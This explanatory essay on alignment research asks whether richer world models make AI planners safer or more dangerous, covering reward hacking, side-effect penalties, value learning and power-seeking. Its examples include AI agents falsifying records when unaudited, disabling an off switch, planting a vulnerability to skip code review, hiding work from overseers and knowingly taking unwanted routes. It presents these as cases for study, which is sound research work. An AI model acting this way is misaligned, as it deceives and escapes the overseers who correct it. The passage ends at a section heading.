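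Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task, with 32 answers to each question. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of the answers was worse than average, and all six involved writing code. In the worst case, picking the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered the share of correct programs by 17 percentage points. Such failures were rare, but results from 32 answers per question don't establish what would happen with thousands. Answers to set questions also leave less room for surprises than plans carried out in the world.

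### Objectives that leave out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an objective whose designers forgot something, a case that random error describes poorly. In the model, people value several features of the world and always want more of each, but the objective covers only some of them. The features compete for limited resources, so beyond some point more of one means less of another.

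Their example is a system that recommends content online. People value its advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and V is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents scarce attention and screen space. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality.

Suppose also that no feature can fall below zero, and that the system starts with high diversity and well-being.

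| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | U | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimization helps until all four features are equal, then begins to hurt. The last step raises U by only 0.14 points and lowers V by 1.86, but the optimizer takes it because U does not measure the loss in V.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process settles down, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value. That alone needn't be a disaster. V eventually falls below any level one cares to name if two further conditions hold:

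- Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns on every feature are the typical reason.
- At least one omitted feature can fall low enough to do that much damage.

Both conditions matter. If people valued two features equally and could always trade one for the other at a constant rate, an optimizer could sacrifice all of one without lowering V. In the table, the floor of zero limits the loss to less than 2 points from the start.

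The model doesn't represent what the optimizer knows, since it assumes that the optimizer eventually reaches the best feasible state for its objective. In practice, a recommender can't use angry posts to trade well-being for revenue if it doesn't know that they keep people watching. Learning more could move it down the table, which would help at first but do harm later.

The same paper also examines two remedies. If the optimizer could hold every omitted feature constant, gains in U would also be gains in V. However, nobody knows how to specify a large and unknown set of things to leave alone. Alternatively, people could replace the objective at regular intervals with one that covers whatever they currently care about most. This works if the optimizer doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to respond. In the paper's model, combining the two methods leads to the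 best possible state.

An objective can also fail by rewarding something extra. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent can reach a valuable goal, but afterwards it spends a very long time in a state that gives little reward. If the objective also gives a small reward for the intermediate step that leads to the goal, the agent gets the most reward by staying at that step forever. This can happen even when the reward for the step is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal, because the agent collects it repeatedly.

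### Good's theorem and who benefits from information

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of the person who uses it. This result is well known in decision theory and seems to count against this worry. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Janina Hosiasson.

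Suppose someone must choose among actions $A_1, \dots, A_n$ and can first make a free observation with possible results $e_1, \dots, e_m$. Deciding without it means choosing one action for all the results. Deciding afterwards means choosing the best action for each:

$$\sum_k P(e_k)\,\max_i EU(A_i \mid e_k) \;\ge\; \max_i \sum_k P(e_k)\, EU(A_i \mid e_k)$$

Here $P(e_k)$ is the probability of a result and $EU(A_i \mid e_k)$ is the expected utility of an action once that result is known. The left side can't be smaller, because anyone who makes the observation can still ignore it.

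Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a version of the two-line proof. Free information can only enlarge an agent's set of strategies, because the agent keeps all its old strategies and gains new ones in which its action depends on what it has learned. He therefore counts acquiring information, under idealized conditions, as a case of instrumental convergence. An agent may even give something up or take a risk to reach a position with more options. He adds that real choices usually open some options and close others, so one set rarely contains all of another.

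The utility in the theorem is the decision-maker's own. Suppose the firm audits its scanner records on a random half of all days, and entering false deliveries scores −40 on an audited day instead of 60. A courier program that doesn't know the audit days expects an average of 10 from false entries, so it chooses plan B, with U = 46 and V = 45. If someone gives it the correct audit schedule for free, it maximizes U by following plan B on audited days and making false entries on the others. Its expected U rises to 53, consistent with the theorem, but expected V falls to 12.5.

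Even for the decision-maker, the theorem covers only averages calculated from that person's own beliefs, so a true fact can still lead to an unlucky choice. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, extends the argument to people who are unsure of what they have observed. *Can free evidence be bad?* finds that the argument doesn't carry over to people who can't put exact numbers on their beliefs, given plausible theories of how such people choose. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion plainly false as a general claim and challenges the proof's assumptions, including the assumption that observing something doesn't change it. These disputes don't affect the courier firm, because even where the theorem holds, it guarantees nothing to anyone except the decision-maker.

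### How the new plans differ and whether the search reaches them

How U and V differ among newly found plans is an empirical question. New knowledge might add mostly plans like the faster route, or plans like the false deliveries. Tests on familiar plans don't settle this, and even tests on a random sample of the new plans can miss a flaw that affects only the highest scores. Gui and colleagues prove that if an objective goes wrong only in its top 1% of scores, the flaw has little effect until the planner draws around 100 candidates. A firm could therefore find nothing wrong when it tests its courier program with ten candidates per delivery, then run into the flaw when it uses a thousand.

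The proofs also assume that the planner compares all the plans its knowledge makes available, which real planners can't do. Suppose the courier program knows how the database works, but each draw has only a one-in-a-million chance of producing the false-delivery plan and otherwise produces plan B. With 1,000 draws per delivery, expected V is about 44.9, so the knowledge does almost no harm. With a million draws, the program finds the false-delivery plan about 63% of the time, and expected V falls to about 4.

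## The case that better world models make plans safer

The courier program did harm because it had learned how a database worked, but a planner can also do harm because it has learned too little. Supporters of richer world models make three independent arguments: richer models help prevent accidents caused by ignorance, a detailed model lets a planner keep track of side effects, and a good enough model of the world includes a model of what people want.

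### Harm that the planner can't foresee

Suppose the parcel robot knows only two routes, the corridor (12 points) and the workshop (15 points), and loses 10 points if it breaks tiles. Tiles dry on the workshop floor one day in five. If the robot knows how often this happens but not on which days, it expects 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 5 = 13 points from the workshop, so it takes that route every day and regularly breaks tiles. If someone adds the workshop's calendar to its world model, it takes the corridor on tile days and its average score rises to 14.4.

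| | Objective ignores breakage | Objective subtracts 10 points for breakage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot doesn't know which days have tiles | Breaks tiles one day in five | Breaks tiles one day in five |
| Robot knows which days have tiles | Breaks tiles one day in five | Breaks no tiles |

Good's theorem did not protect the courier firm because the program's objective left out what the firm cared about. The robot's objective includes the tiles, so free information helps the workshop as well as the robot.

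Caution can partly replace knowledge. With a penalty above 15 points, even the robot without the calendar would stay out of the workshop. But it would also take the slower corridor on the four days in five when the floor is clear.

Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, argue that practical limits make gaps in a system's model inevitable. Designers tend to model what the task requires, so the gaps are likely to include other things that side effects often affect. In their position paper on learned planning models, Klassen and colleagues therefore urge researchers to build systems that learn more effects of each action than the task needs. They add that standard planning competitions wouldn't reveal the problem, because these competitions assume that the model contains everything relevant and that the goal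 covers everything people want.

However, the calendar might also show when nobody is in the workshop, and a planner that scores better when unobserved could use that information.

### A truck, a beaver and a raccoon

A planner might avoid side effects that nobody thought to forbid, provided its world model can describe them. Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues tested this with symbolic planners in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022). These programs define each action by the conditions it requires, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false. A side effect is any change that isn't part of the goal.

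Their main example is the Canadian wildlife domain, a small grid in which a robot truck has to reach a factory. The truck leaks oil onto every cell it touches, and animals can't enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck can clean up to three cells. The truck's goal is only to reach the factory, but the world model includes the oil and its effect on the animals.

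The researchers compared an ordinary planner with planners that also minimized one of three quantities:

- **Changed facts.** The planner counts every fact that the plan changes without the goal asking for it, whether or not anyone would mind.
- **Blocked goals.** The planner counts the animals' goals that were within reach before the plan and are out of reach afterwards.
- **Blocked policies.** The planner counts the cases in which an animal can no longer reach its goal by following its existing policy, even if another route is open.

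| What the planner minimizes | Changed facts | Blocked goals (of 3) | Blocked policies (of 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing extra | 17 | 3 | 3 |
| Changed facts | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Blocked goals | not reported | 1 | not reported |
| Blocked policies | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Leaving more of the world unchanged did not help the animals. In a version of a standard floor-tile problem, the planner that minimized changes made 2 unrequested changes instead of 6, but it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. The planner therefore needed some indication of which changes matter to others, in addition to a rich vocabulary.

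To minimize blocked goals, the planner first gets the truck to the factory in its model and saves a copy of the resulting situation. It then plans for the beaver and the raccoon from that copy, resetting the model after each attempt. Giving up on a goal has a cost, so the cheapest complete plan is the one that leaves the most valuable set of goals within reach. In symbols, the planner minimizes

$$\sum_{(G,i)} w(G,i)\cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{agent } i \text{ can no longer reach goal } G]$$

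where $w(G,i)$ is the weight given to a goal and the bracketed term is 1 if the plan blocks that goal and 0 otherwise. If each weight is the probability that agent $i$ will act next and pursue $G$, the planner minimizes the chance of getting in the next agent's way.

In these tests, planners that avoided side effects took at least ten times as long as the ordinary planner. Extra vocabulary increased the time even when it was useless. In a storage problem, preparing the search took 0.9 seconds, but about 50 seconds after the researchers added two irrelevant duplicates of every object.

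The tests were simpler than most real settings. The researchers wrote the model and the list of possible goals by hand, and the animals acted only after the truck had finished. Klassen and colleagues warn that a planner might protect the goals on its list by disrupting others that nobody listed. They also acknowledge that someone could use the same techniques to restrict other agents on purpose. If the planner were rewarded for trapping animals instead of penalized, it would look for a way to get the truck to the factory and trap as many animals as possible, and it would need the same knowledge of oil to do so.

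### Penalties for closing off options

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, do without a list of other agents' goals. They penalize an agent for putting states of the world out of its own reach:

$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x\in S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is a baseline state and $S$ is the set of all states. $R(s;x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from $s$ to $x$, on a scale from 0 to 1. The designers multiply this penalty by a constant and subtract it from the reward. With a suitable constant, an agent crossing a room walks around a vase, but an agent that has to make an omelette still breaks the eggs.

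A simpler penalty, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline state, is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for breaking more vases, but each additional vase can add less than the one before. Suppose an agent can break any of several vases and can't repair them, and $R$ is 1 for every state it can reach and 0 for the rest. Each broken vase halves the number of states within reach, so the penalty is 0.5 for one vase, 0.75 for two and about 0.999 for ten. The agent then has almost no reason to spare an eleventh. The paper suggests that designers could give some states more weight than others.

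The choice of baseline matters just as much. Krakovna and colleagues tested three baselines in gridworlds, which are simple simulated worlds made of squares:

| Baseline state | Behaviour with some versions of the penalty |
| --- | --- |
| The world at the start | The agent takes a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt, so that a hungry person can't eat it |
| The world if the agent had never acted | The agent earns a reward for saving a vase from a conveyor belt, then puts it back to be smashed |
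| The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent does neither |

In another test, some versions of the penalty let the agent disable its off switch, presumably because staying on keeps more options open. The researchers used a perfect model to predict what would happen without the agent's actions, so these failures came from the penalty.

Neither method can protect a vase if the world model doesn't distinguish a broken one from an intact one. Krakovna and colleagues add that their exact calculation is impractical for anything more complex than a gridworld, because it compares every pair of states. A robot that protects only its own options can also harm people with different abilities. Klassen and colleagues give the example of a tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf, which it can reach but shorter agents can't.

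### A model of what people want

People are part of the world, so a model that predicts the world well must predict them too. Supporters of richer models argue that if an AI has learned what people want, its designers might be able to use that knowledge as the objective instead of listing every possible harm.

In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (2024), Anca Dragan, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, describes how language models changed her concerns. She used to worry that a robot sent to clean a room might clear away a carefully built house of cards because it couldn't tell that "clean up" didn't include the cards. When she now describes the scene to Gemini, Google's language model, it recognizes that the person probably wants to keep them.

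John Wentworth makes a more general argument in *Alignment By Default* (2020). A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would contain their values, because it would contain everything that makes them act as they do, but those values would be hard to find among the molecules. Wentworth therefore sees pointing to the values as the hard part and learning them as comparatively easy.

Wentworth thinks neural networks might make it easier to point an optimizer at human values. Networks trained only to predict often represent the concept "tree" simply, for example as the activity of a single neuron. He calls "tree" a natural abstraction, which means that it summarizes what matters about a tree to things far away and omits details that don't, such as the position of each molecule. He expects human values to be roughly a natural abstraction too, a property of people much as a branching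 pattern is a property of trees. He gives about a 70% chance that networks trained to predict will represent human values simply.

Engineers might then train such a network on human feedback, which is never a perfect measure of what people want. The network could score well by using the model of human values it already has. It could score even better by modelling how people produce the feedback, including their mistakes. Wentworth hopes the data will be good enough to lead the network to human values but too noisy for it to learn the mistakes. He admits that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions.

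He puts the chance that this training works at 10–20% if networks do represent values simply. Although he supports this view and wrote one of its best-known statements, he gives the whole path about a 10% chance of working in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. He expects deception to be the main way it fails, since people who keep whichever systems seem to work may select systems that only look right.

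By 2023, language models offered some evidence on the first part of this argument. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, could tell people which outcomes were good or bad nearly as reliably as an average person. He stressed that people could read these judgements directly, so they could ask a later model about an outcome and use its answer as an adequate "human value function". Barnett concluded that specifying what people value now looked easier than MIRI's researchers had suggested. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes, or that those researchers had expected AI to remain ignorant of human values.

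Some of the disagreement that followed was about what "human values" means. Barnett's evidence concerns the judgements people give when asked. Some of his critics mean what people would want if they knew much more and had reflected much longer, which is harder to check.

A value function also has to be accurate on the outcomes the search finds. As with the reward models in the last section, good accuracy on ordinary outcomes is weak evidence of accuracy on the strange ones that score highest. Dragan reports a weakness under much easier conditions. She asked a language model whether it would make people merely believe they were happy if real happiness were very hard to bring about. When asked for a yes or no with an explanation, it answered no, because the happiness would be fake, but it answered yes when asked only for a yes or no. A planner that could choose the wording of such questions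 could easily raise its score.

### The genie that understands the wish

The best-known reply to this view is a story Rob Bensinger told in 2013, in which someone asks a superintelligent genie to fulfil their values and ends up in a heap of ashes. The wisher reasons that this can't have happened, because a genie too stupid to understand the wish couldn't be superintelligent, and nobody designed it to be cruel. The wisher has forgotten that a genie may understand a wish perfectly and still not care about it.

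Bensinger agreed with the people he was answering that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to understand what its makers meant. But he argued that it would still act on the objective its programmers gave it at the start, when neither they nor the machine could yet define what people value. If it later worked out that they regretted that objective, this would not change what it pursued. The programmers also couldn't use the finished machine's understanding to write its first program, because they had to write that program first.

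That last point depends on the order of events. Bensinger pictured programmers who write an objective first and a machine that acquires most of its knowledge later. Developers of language models largely reverse this order. They first train a network to predict text, which teaches it a great deal about people, and then train it to behave in particular ways. By the time they choose what to reward, the network may already have a model of what people want, though the developers still have to make use of it.

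Dragan thinks developers don't yet know how to reliably make an AI optimize for what it believes people want. They usually train a separate reward model on human feedback instead of extracting those beliefs from the AI. Her main worry is now that an AI will know people would disapprove of a plan and carry it out anyway, because their approval is "not the optimization target we give it." In her example, engineers reward an AI for writing code that passes review and goes into use. The AI learns to get as much code into use as possible, and once it has broader permissions, it plants a vulnerability that lets it skip review.

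She also points out that understanding people can make such an AI more dangerous. An AI that mistakenly thinks its makers want endless code has no reason to hide its work, so they can notice and correct it. If it knows they would object, hiding may be the best way to reach its goal. Dragan's argument assumes that developers have trained the AI to ask for oversight of important decisions. The point about hiding still weakens the claim that understanding people is harmless at worst. Some language-model agents have already recognized that a route was unwanted and taken it anyway.

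### Pointing an objective at a concept

The obvious response is to put the missing concern into the objective. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has proposed a design that he calls objective-driven AI. The system acts by searching its world model for actions that complete a task while also meeting guardrail objectives, which its engineers build in from the start. In the notation of the planning loop, a strict version would be

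$$p^{*} = \arg\max_{p\in C} U(M(p)) \quad\text{subject to}\quad G_j(M(p)) \le 0 \text{ for every } j$$

where each $G_j$ is a guardrail that is positive when the predicted outcome is forbidden. The planner would reject a forbidden plan however well it scored on the task.

Like the penalty for broken tiles, a guardrail works only if the world model represents what the guardrail forbids. This is the best answer to Bensinger's story. An objective can't refer to people's injuries or wishes until the model can represent them, although understanding people doesn't make a machine care about them. Mistakes in the model can also make the guardrail fail, since a false plan that looks harmless in the model can hurt somebody in the world.

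Even with an accurate model, the engineers have to connect the guardrail to the right concept. Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem*, he imagines an AI that shows a person pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. In one world, a genocide is happening in a little-noticed country. The pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as high as one without it, even though they care about genocides they can't see.

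More pictures may not be enough, because people's values depend on things they infer rather than observe, such as whether a friend is really happy. The AI's world model may divide the world differently from how people do and have no variable for these things. It may have a variable but never calculate it, to save computing time, or the available observations may not determine its value.

Improving the model can also break a pointer. Suppose the parcel robot's penalty depends on a variable called "tile broken", and a later model replaces that variable with a detailed description of cracks in ceramic. The new model predicts damage more accurately, but the penalty doesn't refer to anything in it until someone reconnects the two.

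The essay *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* proposes that researchers learn to read concepts directly from an AI's world model. They could then retrain the AI to aim at one of those concepts. Or they could keep only the world model and either train a new policy on it or write a search program for it by hand. The concept could be human values or something more modest, such as carrying out instructions as the speaker meant them.

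Reading an AI's whole mind might be much harder than reading its world model. The essay argues that many parts of an AI have to use its world model, so the model should store information in a consistent format that researchers can decode. An AI's habits and goals don't need a shared format.

Evidence from language models is less encouraging. After researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being there but didn't mention it when the subject was Rome. This suggests that the model doesn't store its information about Rome in one place. The essay suggests that researchers may have overlooked a unified world model, or that only more capable systems will develop one. It also says that a rich world model gives an AI many more possible behaviours, which is close to the opposing view's main claim.

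Giving the parcel robot the calendar protected the tiles only when its objective counted them. An objective that counted the tiles still didn't help unless the robot knew where they were. A planner needs knowledge to avoid particular harms without also giving up harmless plans, but its objective determines whether it uses that knowledge.

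## The case that real agents do not search all plans evenly

The penalty for broken tiles applies when the robot scores routes it has already thought of. A third group of researchers focuses on how the agent comes up with those routes. A courier who is running late could save time by driving along the pavement, but that plan never occurs to most couriers, so they don't weigh it against the fine. On this view, values and habits have much of their effect before any scoring, by shaping which plans the agent thinks of. Dangerous knowledge in the world model then matters only if something leads the agent to build a plan on it.

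Much of the argument comes from Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who publishes these views in his own name.

### Two versions of a schoolboy

In 2022, Turner and Garrett Baker described a mother whose son has been goofing off at school. Suppose she can choose what he will care about. She could make him care about working hard and behaving well, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard and behaving well.

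At first both versions of the boy behave the same way. As the boy who wants high ratings learns more about his mother, he notices that she has a crush on his gym teacher. She rates plans slightly higher if they keep him near the teacher, so he puts less effort into work and spends more time at the gym. When he becomes far smarter, he finds that if he scribbles certain symbols on a blackboard and tilts his head 63 degrees, his model of his mother gives a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9.

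The boy who wants to work hard could know just as much about his mother, but he has no reason to look for the scribble, because scribbling isn't work.

Turner calls the first boy's approach grader optimization, in which an agent mainly aims for a high rating from some evaluator. The evaluator could be hypothetical, such as Albert Einstein judging the plan after long reflection. Turner sees the same problem in searching all possible plans for the one that scores best on a fixed objective, because those plans include every plan that would get an undeservedly high score. He was about 95% confident that people won't train an evaluator that is secure against an equally clever agent, and about 90% confident that they won't even if the evaluator is somewhat cleverer than the agent.

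People also rate plans and pick the best. Turner might think of five things to do with his brother and choose the one that sounds the most fun, but he isn't trying to get a high rating. He can still choose badly if, for example, he is comparing three research projects and passes over the second, which is the best, because he was grumpy when he considered it.

This is a mild case of the optimizer's curse, the tendency of the highest-rated option to be overrated. The curse gets worse as the number of options grows. Turner expects his own errors to stay small because he considers few plans and isn't looking for ones that would fool him.

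### Values as habits of thought

In Turner's account, a value is an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. A liking for candy might consist of thousands of small rules that past rewards have built up. One rule might add getting candy to a person's plan if they are hungry and the plan so far takes them near some. Someone who lost a few of these rules would still like candy.

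Turner imagines the hard-working boy's first day at school. His friends are talking about a video game, and he predicts that if he stays he will daydream through his maths class. So he asks one of them about problem 3 of the homework and starts to walk away. His wish to work hard prompted him to use his world model to predict what would happen if he stayed, and it also shaped his plan.

Values of this kind can have flaws without leading to disaster. Turner describes a kind man who becomes abusive whenever he and his wife are at a particular holiday home. If he knows this, he can stay away. Similarly, an agent that can predict its own thinking may avoid a search that is likely to fool it. A richer world model helps here because it includes the agent's own weaknesses.

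Turner also argues that designers can't freely swap one objective for another in a learned agent. An animal-welfare activist and a businessman rate plans differently, but they also think of different plans, because each has spent years learning about the things they care about. The parcel robot still proposed the same three routes after its objective changed sign, so it is a poor model of an agent whose proposals and values developed together.

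Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that a short list of plans is not safe in itself. If a capable agent considers only two or three plans, something must have selected them very strongly, and that selection may have been slightly off target. He asked why the mother wouldn't end up with a boy who values difficult work and enrols in harder and harder courses while his grades fall.

Shah considered several ways to make the proposals safer. An agent could stick to plans similar to ones people have already tried, but people will eventually want new ones. It could choose from a safe subset of plans, but someone would have to define that subset. Or it could select only weakly among plans, but then the system probably isn't very capable.

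Turner answered that an evaluator must be right about every plan the agent can think of, while a value can be imperfect and still lead to good results. Shah was concerned about values that are wrong from the start. If people train an AI to make diamonds and accidentally reward it for a picture of diamonds, it may learn to make pictures. He thought both designs would be hard to get right and that it was unclear which was better.

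Another commenter imagined the hard-working boy reading some popular neuroscience and asking a friend to operate on his brain so that he can concentrate better. Turner agreed that the boy could make this serious mistake. It is a false plan, and a better understanding of surgery would prevent it.

### What reality fixes and what the agent adds

In *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*, Turner (2026) applies this view to the claim that the danger lies in the space of plans itself. He agrees that reality determines which plans can work. If someone in a long hallway has a few minutes to enter either a room of apples or a room of bananas, and the doors only open one way, no plan will let them eat both. But which room they enter also depends on the person.

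Turner writes $f$ for a plan-generating function, the procedure by which an agent arrives at one plan out of all the possible ones. People who say that the danger is in the task, he argues, are assuming a particular procedure:

$$f_{\text{pure-success}}(\text{Plans}) = \arg\max_{p \in \text{Plans}} S(p)$$

where $S(p)$ is the probability that plan $p$ succeeds. An agent with a different $f$ might consider only safe plans and accept a lower chance of success. The difference is the alignment tax:

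$$\text{tax} = \max_{p \in \text{Plans}} S(p) - \max_{p \in \text{Safe}} S(p)$$

Suppose the parcel robot must deliver within 5 minutes. The fire-alarm route works 98% of the time. The loading bay route works 90% of the time, because a van sometimes blocks the door. The main corridor always takes too long. If no other route does better, the alignment tax is 8 percentage points. The building and the deadline determine the size of this tax, but whether the robot accepts the lower success rate depends on how it chooses plans.

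How many points the robot expects to lose by acting safely also depends on its world model. If the model leaves out the loading bay, the robot can find no safe route that meets the deadline, so it expects to lose the full 98 points. If the bay is added, it expects to lose far fewer.

At one extreme, a task such as torturing everyone forever has no safe plan, so any attempt to succeed is dangerous. At the other, a safe plan works as well as any other, so the tax is zero and the danger comes entirely from how the agent chooses among plans.

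Turner uses "AI psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI computes its next action. One commenter pointed out that this definition covers any probability distribution over an agent's possible behaviours, including one that rules out unsafe actions. The definition is so broad that the claim that psychology matters is close to a truism. The claim is still useful against arguments presented as independent of how an agent chooses.

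### Most goals and most successful plans

Turner separates two claims that people often confuse. Instrumental convergence is the claim that most goals give an agent reason to take similar steps, such as gaining power. Success-conditioned convergence, as he calls it, is the claim that most plans that achieve a hard goal are dangerous. The dialogue *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* shifts from the first claim to the second when it goes from agents that want power to a list of plans for curing cancer.

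Either claim can be true without the other. Suppose a robot could receive any of ten errands, and nine go better if it first takes the building's only charging socket. This is convergence over goals, but there may be a hundred ways to complete each errand, and only a few may involve taking the socket.

The case for danger relied earlier on Rob Bensinger's argument about a random successful plan. Bensinger weighted the plans by length, and Turner replies that this weighting is an assumption about the agent. For example, suppose that only three plans would get the parcel delivered. Written out in some language, the alarm plan takes 10 bits, the corridor plan 12 and the loading bay plan 13.

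| How the robot draws a plan | Chance of the alarm plan |
| --- | --- |
| All three plans are equally likely | 33% |
| Each extra bit halves a plan's probability | 73% |
| The robot copies a random past delivery, and none used the alarm | 0% |

The same three plans are available in every row, so the different results come entirely from how the robot draws one.

Turner's objection shows that Bensinger's conclusion depends on his separate prediction that the plans of trained systems will resemble random draws, but it doesn't refute that prediction.

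### Gas in two containers

A commenter on Turner's essay replied that a fact about most plans can still be the right first explanation of what one agent does. If two equal containers of gas are joined by an open sliding door, someone who closes the door will almost certainly fail to trap more than 55% of the particles on one side, because very few arrangements of the particles are that uneven. With 100 particles, such an imbalance occurs about 27% of the time, but with a million, the odds against it are more than $10^{2000}$ to one.

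In principle, a device could track the gas particles and move the door fast enough to let them through in only one direction. That doesn't make the usual explanation wrong when a person closes an ordinary door. Similarly, if nearly every program that led to the invention of mind uploading would kill everyone, that might be the main reason a particular AI that invented it killed everyone. The commenter wasn't sure that AI resembles the gas, but argued that the comparison can't be dismissed just because a safe AI is possible in principle.

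Turner partly disagreed. He said that, whatever is true of most programs, it would be wrong to blame the programs themselves and ignore how people arrive at one. He added that the importance of psychology depends on the task and its alignment tax. The commenter thought blaming the space of programs was acceptable if everyone understands that this means a random draw from it, as people do when they talk about gas.

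The comparison is a good answer to someone who says only that other distributions are possible. But physicists have strong evidence that the particles spread out evenly, and nobody has similar evidence that training picks evenly among successful plans. Developers also try to influence which behaviours training produces, like someone who installs a device at the door, though how well their methods work is an empirical question.

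### When a decision procedure tends towards power

Turner also helped work out when convergence over goals does occur. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) starts with a simplified version of Pac-Man, the video game in which a character avoids ghosts in a maze. Pac-Man can run into a ghost and die, or stay alive and reach either a cherry or an apple. The agent assigns the values 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes and picks the one with the highest value.

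| Value of ghost | Value of cherry | Value of apple | Outcome chosen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple |

Pac-Man stays alive in four of the six cases. For every set of values that leads him to the ghost, swapping the ghost's value with the cherry's or the apple's gives a set that keeps him alive. Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if swaps like these redirect its choice from one group of outcomes, $A$, to another, $B$. If $n$ swaps do this and never produce the same settings twice, then among all the rearrangements of any given settings,

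$$\#\{\text{settings that favour } B\} \;\ge\; n \times \#\{\text{settings that favour } A\}.$$

Here $n$ is 2, because four is twice two. In this account, staying alive counts as seeking power because it keeps more options open. A procedure that always runs into the ghost, whatever its settings, is not retargetable.

The agent doesn't have to be a perfect optimizer. The result also covers one that picks a final outcome at random, since two of the three outcomes require survival. Pressing buttons at random, however, would probably get Pac-Man killed early in a real game. Turner and Tadepalli compare the two cases to driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random.

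Their second example shows why an agent's abilities matter. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player collects keys, swords and other items. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room, so changing the items' values couldn't make it leave. Suppose a better algorithm can explore the next three rooms, one of which contains a sword. If it stays in the first room for the key when keys are worth more than swords, it will leave to get the sword when the two values are swapped.

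Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that most reward functions would eventually train agents that seek power in the real world. Turner has argued elsewhere that the result can apply to a planner that considers only the outcomes it knows how to reach. A richer world model could then create a tendency to seek power by adding many reachable outcomes that require it.

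The theorem counts all settings equally, whether or not developers would choose them. In the table, a wish to meet the ghost counts as much as a wish for fruit. The theorem also doesn't apply to every way of building an agent. Turner gives the example of imitation, where it may be hard to get even a perfect imitator to do a backflip if nobody in the training data can do one.

### Whether training for success overrides habits

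Turner allows for a weaker claim, that training an AI very hard for success might by default make it select dangerous plans, largely because there are so many of them. He thinks the argument needs this kind of claim, about how training affects an agent. He takes a similar view of the argument that companies will deploy success-maximizing agents because they make more money. That argument is about economic competition, so someone still has to show that companies would give up safety for more success.

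A simple calculation shows how training could override habits. Suppose the parcel robot starts out proposing the corridor almost every time and the alarm once in a million times. Its objective gives the corridor 12 points and the alarm 16. Engineers train it to score well but penalize it for moving away from its original habits. If the penalty has strength β and takes its usual form, the best policy under it gives each plan a probability of

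$$\pi(p) \propto \pi_0(p)\, e^{U(p)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_0(p)$ is the plan's probability before training and $U(p)$ its score.

| Strength of the penalty, β | How often the trained robot uses the alarm |
| --- | --- |
| Very large | 1 time in 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1 time in about 18,000 |
| 0.25 | About 90% of the time |
| Close to 0 | Almost always |

The robot follows its old habit when the penalty is strong, but switches to the plan with the 4-point advantage when the penalty is weak. A plan that starts with probability zero stays at zero for any β above zero.

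Real training may not get that far, because it can't reward a plan that the robot never tries, and a one-in-a-million plan may never come up. Similarly, an algorithm that never leaves the first room of Montezuma's Revenge can't learn from the rewards outside it. But a robot that practises inside its world model can try far more routes, and it can find out what the alarm does without setting it off. If its model includes the fire-safety manual, simulated practice could weaken its habit of leaving the alarm out of its plans.

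To settle this question, researchers would have to compare the plans an agent proposes before and after heavy training for success, on tasks where a harmful plan works better than the safe one. If the agent still rarely proposes the harmful plan, including on unfamiliar tasks, then its habits are limiting its search, as Turner describes. If its proposals come to depend only on the score, it will behave much like a planner that searches everything it knows.

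## The case for limiting what the agent knows or how hard it searches

If heavy training can weaken an agent's habits, its designers may want limits that don't depend on those habits. A fourth group of researchers accepts that nobody can write an objective without gaps, and looks for ways to cap the harm, whatever those gaps are. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways to restrain an AI. Its designers could limit its knowledge to one narrow field, give it few ways to act, shorten its planning horizon, or have a second AI check what it proposes. Another approach restricts how far a search can stray from plans that people already trust.

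### Choosing at random from the best one per cent

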